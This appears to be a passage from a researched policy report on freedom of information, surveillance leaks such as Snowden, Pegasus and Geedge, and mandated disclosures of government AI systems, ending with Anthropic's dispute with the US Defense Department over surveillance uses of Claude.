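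The evidence that AI caused a lasting surge in requests is weak. Requests to British central government fell to 20,592 in the first three months of 2026, 10% below the same period in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Departments answered 89% of requests on time, up from 76% a year earlier, and fully granted 37% of those they could resolve, up from 28%. AI also cannot explain most of the long decline in openness before then, because chatbots became widely available only at the end of 2022. The share of requests granted in full fell from 57% in 2010 to 34% in 2023 and 29% in 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *Government transparency hits new record low* (2025).

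Other countries have reported similar pressure. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. In almost all of them, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method can't establish how much of any increase AI caused.

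Governments' responses to AI-generated requests could restrict access more than the extra requests themselves do. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for FOI requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues note that fees are quick to introduce but often make access less equal. A company that resells records could afford a fee more easily than a tattoo artist asking 50 agencies for camera images, so fees might discourage scrutiny while much of the commercial demand remains.

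### How officials avoid disclosure

Officials can keep information from requesters without changing the law by not creating a record, keeping it where nobody will search, refusing the request, or delaying until the answer no longer matters. In May 2026, David Morens, a former US official, appeared in court on felony charges of concealing communications about virus research from FOIA requests. Prosecutors allege that he used a private Gmail account for official business, according to The Intercept's *Dodging FOIA Could Now Mean Arrest and Strip Search* (2026). The article accuses the Trump administration of hypocrisy for treating such evasion as a crime.

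Officials' unrecorded conversations are harder to study because they leave no documents to request. A reader commenting on the Global Anticorruption Blog's review warns that advisers who expect their advice to be published may write whatever makes them look good. The reader also notes that disclosure rules can push agencies to put unwritten practices on paper.

Refusals are easier to measure. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, collected 99,396 FOI requests sent since 2010 through MuckRock, a website that helps the public file them. Many users send the same request to several agencies, so they could compare how governments treated identical requests. Agencies in states with more corruption convictions per head refused more often. But among identical requests, the strictness of a state's written FOI law had no significant relationship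 with refusals.

This complicates Cordis and Warren's result, because they classified states by their written laws. A state could pass a strong law and go on refusing as many requests as before. They found larger changes where officials faced strong liabilities, which makes sense if enforcement matters more than wording. Fisman and colleagues also cite research finding that foreign aid projects had better results after donor agencies opened their records, but only if people could appeal a refusal.

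Elections give officials a reason to stall. Fisman and colleagues counted a request as a failure if the agency refused it or didn't resolve it by a deadline based on election dates. On average, an election in the next 180 days made no difference to the failure rate, which was about 37% overall. But in the quarter of states with the most corruption convictions, it raised the rate by 11.1 percentage points. Refusals accounted for most of the increase.

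In January 2015, for example, journalists in Chicago requested dashcam footage of a police officer fatally shooting Laquan McDonald, a 17-year-old. The mayoral election was a month away. Police refused, and the city released the footage only that November, after a court fight. More than 3,000 internal emails later revealed that the mayor's office had worked with city lawyers to delay disclosure until after the election, but they came out too late for voters to take this into account.

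Disclosed information can also help officials find people to pressure. The University of Virginia School of Law's *The Darker Side of Sunshine Laws* describes a message that a member of Congress left for a lobbyist in 2010, noting that the lobbyist had donated to other members of her committee and saying she was surprised not to have received a donation herself. Public donation records make it easy to compare donations in this way.

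### From corruption to surveillance

Surveillance and intelligence agencies refuse requests unusually often. Among requests filed through MuckRock that ended in refusal or full release, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency refused well over 60%. The Federal Bureau of Investigation refused nearly 35%, and US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, refused a similar share. City agencies refused 15%. These figures exclude replies that the agency has no matching documents, which MuckRock says agencies sometimes give even when the requester knows the record exists.

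Some of these refusals protect real investigations or intelligence sources, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that an agency is hiding misconduct. But agencies can also use the exemptions to withhold basic facts about a system. In 2013 a journalist asked police departments in Massachusetts for lists of their equipment, including surveillance equipment. Many declined, arguing that the lists could help someone plan an attack. Fisman and colleagues say it is debatable whether the few departments that answered released too much.

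The corruption studies also concern conduct that is already a crime. In the American states, local officials could be charged by federal prosecutors, over whom they had no authority. Misusing a surveillance system may break no law, as the case of the Idaho sheriff showed. When an agency follows its own rules in recording everyone who drives past, an FOI request will not uncover an offence. Public anger may still lead a council to cancel the contract, but that success would not show up in conviction rates or corruption indexes.

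The findings on fiscal transparency probably apply best to the purchase of surveillance systems. Contracts and invoices for cameras resemble other spending records, and a city can publish them without revealing where anyone drove. These records would help outsiders spot an inflated price or a feature the council never approved, but they wouldn't help outsiders catch an officer using the system to follow an ex-partner.

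Brazil's audits could be a model for finding that kind of abuse without opening the logs to everyone. Inspectors could choose police departments by lottery, read their complete search records and publish the findings with license plates removed. Milwaukee's plan for its Fire and Police Commission to check random samples of searches is a smaller version of this. Brazil's audits reduced corruption by 8%, but inspections of police searches may not reduce misuse by the same amount. The Brazilian results also suggest that inspections would achieve much less if nobody could prosecute or dismiss officers caught misusing the system.

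## What have leaks of surveillance records changed?

Leaks can reveal records from agencies that refuse most requests. In 2011 the ACLU and The New York Times sued under FOIA for a classified report on how the US government interpreted its power to demand business records, and a judge let the government withhold it. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The order required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of all calls within the United States or between the United States and other countries.

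*ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes the programme behind the order. Since 2006 the NSA had been collecting the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls, but not what people said. Analysts started with a number they linked to terrorism and searched for every number in contact with it, then repeated the search twice, each time on the newly found numbers. If, hypothetically, each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the first round would reach 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third a million.

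### The end of bulk phone records

The leaked order gave people the evidence they needed to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was watching them. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so after the leak it could show that the NSA had its records. The Second Circuit let the case proceed and ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorized collection on this scale.

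By then the programme had narrowed. In January 2014 President Barack Obama limited searches to two rounds of contacts, which would cut their reach by 99% in the example above, and required a judge to approve each starting number. The same month, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November.

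The leak was probably necessary for these changes, since neither Congress nor the public could debate a programme most of them didn't know about. A deadline also helped. A reform bill had failed in the Senate in November 2014, but the law behind the programme was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its supporters needed a new vote to renew it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called the appeals ruling "mostly symbolic" because the law the court interpreted had only three weeks left.

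Under the 2015 law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested only those connected to particular numbers. The NSA suspended this smaller programme in 2019 and deleted the records it had collected, and its legal authority to run the programme expired in March 2020. The oversight board found that the programme had cost $100 million over four years and led to one new investigation. These poor results probably did as much as the leak to end it.

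The leak did little for the people whose records the NSA had used. *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules* (Hanna, 2020) describes the case of four Somali immigrants convicted in 2013 of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. After the leak, officials defended the programme by saying it had helped investigators find one of the four, Basaaly Moalin, which is how the defendants learned that the NSA had his phone records. In 2020 an appeals court held that the programme had broken the law and was probably unconstitutional, but it upheld the convictions because it found that the phone records hadn't tainted the evidence used at trial. It also found that the classified file didn't support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case.

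### The surveillance that grew

Snowden's documents also exposed how the NSA used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This provision, enacted in 2008, let intelligence agencies make American internet and phone companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also obtain Americans' messages to and from those targets.

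This surveillance has expanded since the leak. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 89,138 targets in 2013, and its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 for 2025, nearly four times as many. The number rose by 20% in 2025, the year a court approved using Section 702 against international drug trafficking.

The leak led the government to publish these figures. In June 2013 Obama told the intelligence agencies to declassify as much as they safely could about certain surveillance programmes, and ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* says that they released thousands of pages. ODNI published its first annual figures a year later, and Congress has since required ODNI to publish many of them. This system-level disclosure has lasted, and it exposes no individual's messages.

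The published figures include how often the FBI searches the collected data for Americans. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although they rose by about a third in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2015 law also required the government to review important surveillance court opinions for release. An opinion it published in 2023 described large numbers of improper FBI searches, including some about protesters. Congress then wrote stricter FBI rules into law in 2024. The leak was only a distant cause of the decline in searches, because the FBI had already begun changing its search software under pressure from the court and the Justice Department.

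Individuals still struggle to challenge surveillance under Section 702, enacted in 2008. Snowden's documents revealed that prosecutors had used evidence gathered under the law without telling defendants. Between 2023 and 2025, prosecutors gave notice of foreign intelligence evidence in 12 criminal proceedings, but none of it was gathered under Section 702, according to ODNI. The foundation that runs Wikipedia sued over the NSA's interception of internet traffic, relying partly on what the leaks had revealed. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because a trial would have exposed state secrets.

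Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted this the day before. Collection continued because existing court authorizations last until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The current one runs until 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

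*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to restore the law before then by adding it to the annual defence bill. Officials say Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Opponents want the FBI to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Snowden's documents helped start this argument, but the immediate cause of the lapse was a loss of Democratic support after President Trump chose a loyalist to lead ODNI.

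### Did the news frighten readers?

Learning about surveillance can change how people behave. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising and reached about 3.0 million a month just before June 2013. Within two months they fell 27%, to about 2.2 million, and didn't recover. Comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

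Penney concluded that people had avoided lawful reading because they thought the government might be watching. If so, a leak that restrained the NSA also made some readers more cautious. But the surveillance caused their fear, and secrecy would have prevented that fear only by keeping them unaware of the surveillance.

Other events could explain part of the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 led many people to read about terrorism, so views might have fallen that summer without any leak. Penney dropped the article on Hamas from one version of the analysis because fighting in Gaza had caused a similar spike, but a general surge of interest is harder to remove. His traffic counts also left out mobile phones as many readers were switching to them, though this is a weaker objection because it would have affected the comparison articles too.

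The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found related evidence in Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After June 2013, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Together, the two studies make some chilling effect likely, though its size and duration are much less certain.

### A list of 50,000 phone numbers

In July 2021, seventeen news organizations began publishing the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit newsroom, had obtained the list and concluded that government clients of NSO Group, an Israeli company, had chosen the numbers as possible targets for Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. NSO denied that it was a list of Pegasus targets.

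Reporters identified more than 1,000 of the people on the list, including 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials. Being on the list didn't prove that anyone had hacked the person's phone. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones and found 23 infected with Pegasus and attempts to infect another 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, sometimes because the owner had replaced the phone. The 67 phones weren't a random sample, so the results can't show how many of the 50,000 phones NSO's clients attacked.

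On 3 November 2021, less than four months after the first stories, the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist that restricts American companies from supplying it with technology. The department said foreign governments had used NSO's tools against journalists, activists and others. The timing suggests the leak helped, but the government already had plenty of evidence, because researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had been documenting Pegasus attacks since 2016.

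The leak had less effect where the suspected client was the country's own government. India's Supreme Court appointed a committee to examine claims that Indian officials had used Pegasus on journalists and opposition politicians. The committee found malware on five of 29 phones but couldn't establish that it was Pegasus, and the chief justice said the government hadn't cooperated.

A lawsuit that began before the leak has put the tightest legal limit on NSO. WhatsApp's owner sued in October 2019 after WhatsApp discovered an attack on its users, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). NSO argued unsuccessfully that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) reports that a judge ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024 and a jury awarded damages in 2025.

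In October 2025 the judge permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the damages from $168 million to about $4 million, according to Al Jazeera's *USA* (2025). Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, or about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 users NSO had targeted. The injunction matters much more to NSO than the money. The company told the court that such an order could force it out of business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*.

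NSO has appealed. The Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief defending the injunction in May 2026, according to CPJ (2026). In June, WhatsApp (2026) asked the court to hold NSO in contempt for continuing to target its users. WhatsApp could do this because it can see attacks on its own service, whereas a leaked list doesn't show what NSO did afterwards.

### Russia's market in stolen records

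In Russia, people can buy the kind of records that elsewhere usually become public only through a leak. Corrupt police officers and phone company employees look up someone's calls, flights or address and sell the results through middlemen, a trade known in Russian as *probiv*. The investigative group Bellingcat wrote in *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) that a few hundred euros in cryptocurrency could buy passenger lists, home addresses and phone records with locations.

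Bellingcat, working with the Russian website The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN, used such records to investigate the August 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They examined the call records of people linked to Russia's nerve agent work and found contacts with officers of the FSB, the domestic security service. They then compared those officers' flights with Navalny's. Any single match could have been a coincidence, but members of one FSB unit had travelled to the same cities as him at about the same times on more than 30 trips since 2017. Outsiders were using a method similar to Flock's convoy search to investigate the secret police.

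Navalny then telephoned one of the men, Konstantin Kudryavtsev, while posing as an aide to a senior official. Kudryavtsev described helping to clean Navalny's clothes and said the poison had been in the underpants. The FSB called the recording a fake. President Vladimir Putin said the security services had reason to watch Navalny but denied that they had tried to kill him.

Almost all the consequences came from abroad. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on several of the named officers in August 2021. Russia opened no criminal case over the poisoning, arrested Navalny when he returned in January 2021, and held him until he died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. The investigation is among the strongest examples of citizens using surveillance records to expose a state, but it did little to restrain the Russian state because neither the country's courts nor its parliament would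 act on it.

Sellers in this market don't ask buyers about their motives. Fraudsters use stolen bank details to make convincing calls to account holders, and a stalker can order an ex-partner's call history as easily as a reporter can order an FSB officer's. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, an activist, tested whether the market also sold results from Moscow's facial recognition cameras. She sent a seller her own photograph and 16,000 roubles, then worth about $200. The seller, who had no way of knowing that the photograph showed the customer, sent her a list of places where the cameras had apparently recorded her over the previous month.

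Russia has responded by protecting its officers and punishing the trade in leaked data. A law signed in December 2020 restricted publication of personal information about security officials. In November 2024 Russia made it a crime to collect, use or pass on illegally obtained personal data, with up to ten years in prison for the most serious cases, and raised fines for companies that leak data. Ordinary Russians needed some protection of this kind, but journalists who buy records to investigate officials now risk prosecution under the same law, and the FSB can keep searching the databases.

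### Documents from a Chinese supplier

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells governments equipment that inspects and blocks internet traffic. In September 2025, Amnesty International, the campaign group Justice For Myanmar, The Globe and Mail and other partners published findings from more than 100,000 internal Geedge documents. The documents showed that Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and described how its systems detect tools for evading censorship and trace traffic to individual users. Days later, a much larger collection of files, including source code, appeared online.

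The files mainly help outsiders understand what the equipment can do. Programmers who build anti-censorship tools can study how Geedge recognizes those tools and change their traffic to avoid detection, although Geedge can study the same files and change its methods. Campaigners also learned which foreign companies' products Geedge relied on, and those companies may be easier to pressure than the governments that bought the system.

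By the end of 2025, none of the four customer governments had announced that it would stop using Geedge's equipment. Myanmar's military, which had seized power in 2021, had little reason to give up a censorship system just because foreigners had read its specifications. The leak could have hurt Geedge's sales more than is publicly known, since later negotiations that went badly might never become public.

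### How leaks differ from records requests

The table compares what each disclosure contained with the clearest constraint that followed.

| Leak | What it contained | Clearest constraint | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | Secret orders and programme documents | End of bulk phone records | Expiring law; poor results |
| Pegasus Project, 2021 | Phone numbers of possible targets | US trade blacklist | Earlier research on Pegasus |
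| Navalny investigation, 2020 | Officers' calls and travel | Foreign sanctions | Outrage over the poisoning |
| Geedge, 2025 | Product and customer documents | None announced by customers | – |

Leaks reveal much more about secret agencies than freedom of information laws do, but outsiders can't decide when one will happen or what it will cover. Someone filing information requests can ask several police departments for the same month of search logs and compare the answers, whereas a leak contains only what its source could access and chose to copy. Editors then choose what to publish, and readers seldom see the rest. Officials who think the published account is misleading may be unable to correct it without revealing more secrets.

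Snowden's critics say he copied far more than he needed. A US House committee reported in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to individual privacy. His supporters dispute the number, arguing that investigators counted files he could have opened rather than files he took. The journalists who received the documents published only a small part of them, which limited the damage but left a few newsrooms to decide which national secrets the public should see.

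The harm to bystanders depends more on what a record contains than on how it became public. A Geedge product manual identifies few private individuals, but everyone on the Pegasus list was a possible victim, so the journalists didn't publish the full list and contacted many of the people on it before naming them. FOI officers are supposed to redact records before release, but this can fail, as it did when police logs exposed millions of searched license plates.

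Leakers also take risks that requesters don't. American prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Russian media reported the arrest of a Samara police officer suspected of supplying flight data used in the Navalny investigation, and Russia later put Bellingcat's lead investigator, Christo Grozev, on a wanted list. Requesters more often face delays and legal costs. The danger probably stops many people from leaking evidence of abuse, and those who still do may be unusually determined or have another government's protection.

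### Leak or theft?

A criminal breach can involve the same kind of records as a public-interest leak. In 2024 hackers stole records of calls and texts from nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022, and demanded money to delete them. The NSA had collected similar records in bulk, but Snowden leaked the order to collect them rather than the records themselves. His leak revealed the government's conduct without showing whom any Verizon customer had called.

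Sources can have several motives and may lie about them, so motive alone doesn't reliably tell the two apart. It is easier to check whether the material reveals misconduct, whether someone removed private details before publication, and whether the full files went to people who could keep them safe. The Navalny investigation clearly revealed misconduct, but the reporters paid people who were selling other Russians' secrets to anyone. The payments were easier to justify because the Russian authorities refused to investigate an attempted murder and could have obtained the same records without paying.

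These differences matter little under American law. Courts have generally barred people charged under the Espionage Act from arguing in their defence that a disclosure served the public interest. If Snowden went on trial, the jury might therefore never hear that an appeals court had found the phone records programme unlawful.

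## Do compulsory disclosures show what AI systems can infer?

Legislatures can also order agencies and companies to describe their own systems, so that the public doesn't have to wait for a leak. These disclosures usually reveal that a system exists, who supplies it and what it is for, but seldom what it infers about people or how often those inferences are wrong.

### Europe's register and its closed section

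The European Union's AI Act requires a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in schools, in hiring and by police. Suppliers must register a system before selling it, and public bodies must register their use of it, but private firms that only use a system don't have to register. Suppliers that consider one of their listed systems exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, though with less detail, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. Earlier drafts of a 2026 amendment would have dropped that duty.

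Anyone will be able to search most of the database. But under the rule in the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can open. Entries in this section are also shorter, compared with the list of required fields in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

| Information | Most high-risk systems | Police, migration and border systems |
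|---|---|---|
| Supplier and name of system | Public | Regulators only |
| Intended purpose | Public | Regulators only |
| Data used and operating logic | Public | Not in the database |
| Summary of a public body's fundamental rights assessment | Public | Not in the database |

The field for data and operating logic is most likely to show what a system can infer, but entries for police systems omit it, even in the regulators' section. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

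Nobody has learned much from the database yet, because the Commission doesn't expect to open it until the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*). Formally, the duty to register began on 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*). However, the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). Companies may therefore have to register systems whose legal definition isn't yet in force, in a database that isn't open. The delay also gives suppliers a reason to launch risky products early, because the Act exempts existing systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

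### What the US inventory revealed about a face recognition app

The United States already publishes more about its immigration and border systems than the EU plans to. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, under rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report what problem each tool is meant to solve, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it involves personal data. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is any AI that is part of a national security system. Other agencies can withhold information that FOIA exempts, but they can't withhold it to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

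Agencies must answer further questions about a deployed tool if it is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These questions include whether the agency has tested the tool, whether anyone independent has reviewed it, and how people can appeal.

The inventory is a poor measure of how fast the government is adopting AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a one-year rise of 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency began reporting research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

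The entry for Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints, is much more informative than these totals. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) records that the public first learned of the app on 26 June 2025, when 404 Media reported on a leaked ICE email. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, listed the app seven months later, in January 2026.

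According to DHS's entry *Mobile Fortify*, ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. The app captures faces, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents and sends them to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. The entry also first officially confirmed that the Japanese company NEC supplies the technology, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes. Eight months after officers began using the app, ICE marked all eight safeguards on the form as "in-progress", including testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal.

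ICE's entry gives no error rate and no number of scans, and refers readers to CBP for details of the models. Biometric Update adds that nothing in the inventory explains how DHS's face recognition systems connect, so readers must piece this together from separate entries. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used other federal records to establish how many face images the app can draw on. A privacy assessment specific to the app might have answered some of these questions. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), DHS's preliminary review found that the app required an assessment, but privacy officers decided that existing documents were enough.

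Other entries are vaguer about what the software infers. DHS describes an ICE plate-reading tool as finding "potentially relevant vehicle movements and patterns that might otherwise be missed", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A driver reading this can tell that software may draw conclusions from their journeys, but not which journeys look suspicious. Entries often omit accuracy too. In an earlier DHS inventory, only 16% of contractor-built tools came with any performance metrics, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

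### How agencies avoided the harder questions

An agency can skip the questions about safeguards by deciding that a tool isn't high-impact. DHS did this for 46 tools that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact, compared with 51 that it accepted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants to help deportation officers find leads. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only addresses and that these aren't a principal basis for a decision, even though an address can determine which homes officers visit.

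Just Security, a law and policy website, found that in an earlier inventory DHS had also often treated a tool as having no impact on rights if a person reviewed its output. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether a tool is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover ELITE.

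Agencies also left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses, according to Brookings. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact tool that didn't meet its minimum standards by 3 April 2026, but DHS didn't update its inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing sections by then, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the tools had met the standards in the meantime.

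Some entries became less informative. DHS had previously listed ICE's plate-reading tool as operational since September 2025. ICE moved it back to "pilot" status, in which the minimum standards don't fully apply, and deleted the answers about safeguards. CBP downgraded a face-matching tool for travellers without explanation and erased its earlier answers. ICE also retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop gives no official reason for the retirement, and a Brookings researcher guessed that the tool hadn't worked as intended.

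There is little sign that disclosure restrained face recognition. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ICE was planning to give potentially more than a thousand police agencies an app that checks immigration status by face. Opponents in Congress have at least used what is known about Mobile Fortify to draft a bill that would restrict it to ports of entry, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*.

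### British records and New York's surveillance policies

Britain's government began asking public bodies to publish algorithmic transparency records in 2021 and made them compulsory for central departments in 2024. Each record explains what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff use its output and what could go wrong. The duty covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. It is government policy rather than a statute, and it exempts national security. It doesn't bind local police forces, so those that run facial recognition vans can choose whether to publish a record.

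Departments were slow to comply. A parliamentary committee found that they and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. Britain's FOI law revealed more about one important system. In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used it to obtain an internal analysis of software that looks for fraud in applications for welfare advances, which showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The charity knew to ask for the analysis because it had spent years compiling its own register of government algorithms.

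In the United States, more than 20 cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances. Many, such as Oakland's, require elected officials to approve each technology before police can use it. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires only disclosure, not the city council's approval. The police must publish a policy for each surveillance technology and allow public comment on it. The policy must cover the technology's capabilities, the rules for its use, and how the data is kept and shared.

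The POST Act did lead to some disclosures. After it passed, the city stopped letting the police department keep certain purchases secret, and campaigners obtained contracts showing that the department had spent at least $159 million since 2007 through a little-known fund. The purchases included face recognition software and devices that imitate phone masts to locate phones.

The policies were less useful. The police department's inspector general, who must audit compliance, reported in 2022 that police had published the required documents but often covered several technologies in one policy and reused the same general language. Many policies didn't name the outside agencies that could receive the data. The department could therefore comply with most of the law's wording while telling residents little about any particular device. In 2025 the council amended the law to require more specific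 policies and to make police name the recipients. The audit probably helped, because it gave council members a list of gaps to close.

### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Journalists learned far more about a welfare system in Rotterdam, because they obtained the software itself. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated some of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent more than a year requesting records about the system before the city released the model file and a list of its 315 inputs. The city also accidentally included training data on 12,707 past investigations, without names, in the code of some charts it released.

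With a working copy of the model, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED could run experiments instead of relying on the city's description. They fed it profiles of welfare recipients, changed one characteristic at a time, and recorded how the score changed. They then varied combinations of characteristics, because the model used 500 decision trees and the effect of one answer could depend on many others.

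Their investigation, published in March 2023, found that the model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents and people who weren't fluent in Dutch. Some inputs recorded caseworkers' personal judgments, including comments on someone's appearance. The model registered only whether a caseworker had written such a comment, so praise and criticism could have the same effect. The city's own performance charts suggested that the model was little better than random selection at finding rule-breakers.

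A register entry would probably have described this system as helping staff select cases for review, which is accurate but omits the details that mattered. The investigation didn't shut the model down, because Rotterdam had already suspended it in 2021 after the city's audit office warned about biased results. The city later concluded that it could never rule out bias or the appearance of it. Officials may have been willing to release the file because the model was no longer in use. Agencies elsewhere in Europe that were still using their models mostly refused similar requests from Lighthouse.

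The model file was also much safer to release than the training data. It contained rules for scoring people rather than records about them. Someone who knew a recipient's age, family and work history might have found that person's record in the training data. The journalists needed that data as well as the model file to test the model thoroughly, but they didn't need to publish it.

### What AI developers must disclose

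Two recent sets of rules make AI developers publish information about their most advanced models, but neither requires them to report surveillance uses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out by AI. Tracking millions of people could do great harm without meeting that definition, which also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

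One provision of SB 53 could help a little. Developers releasing a new frontier model must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A company would therefore have to disclose a general ban on surveillance, but not a special exception for one government customer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could decide that mass surveillance counts. But most of the paperwork goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model, and the code doesn't require developers to publish a list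 of customers who use the model to watch people.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The public learned about the most prominent dispute over AI surveillance from journalists and the parties themselves. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, which makes Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 news organizations, often citing unnamed officials, reported that the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

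In a public statement explaining Anthropic's position on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Both could be telling the truth if the department didn't count analysing purchased data as surveillance. The disagreement was therefore largely about inference, and the federal inventory couldn't have clarified it because the department is exempt.

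Publicity didn't win Anthropic the terms it wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

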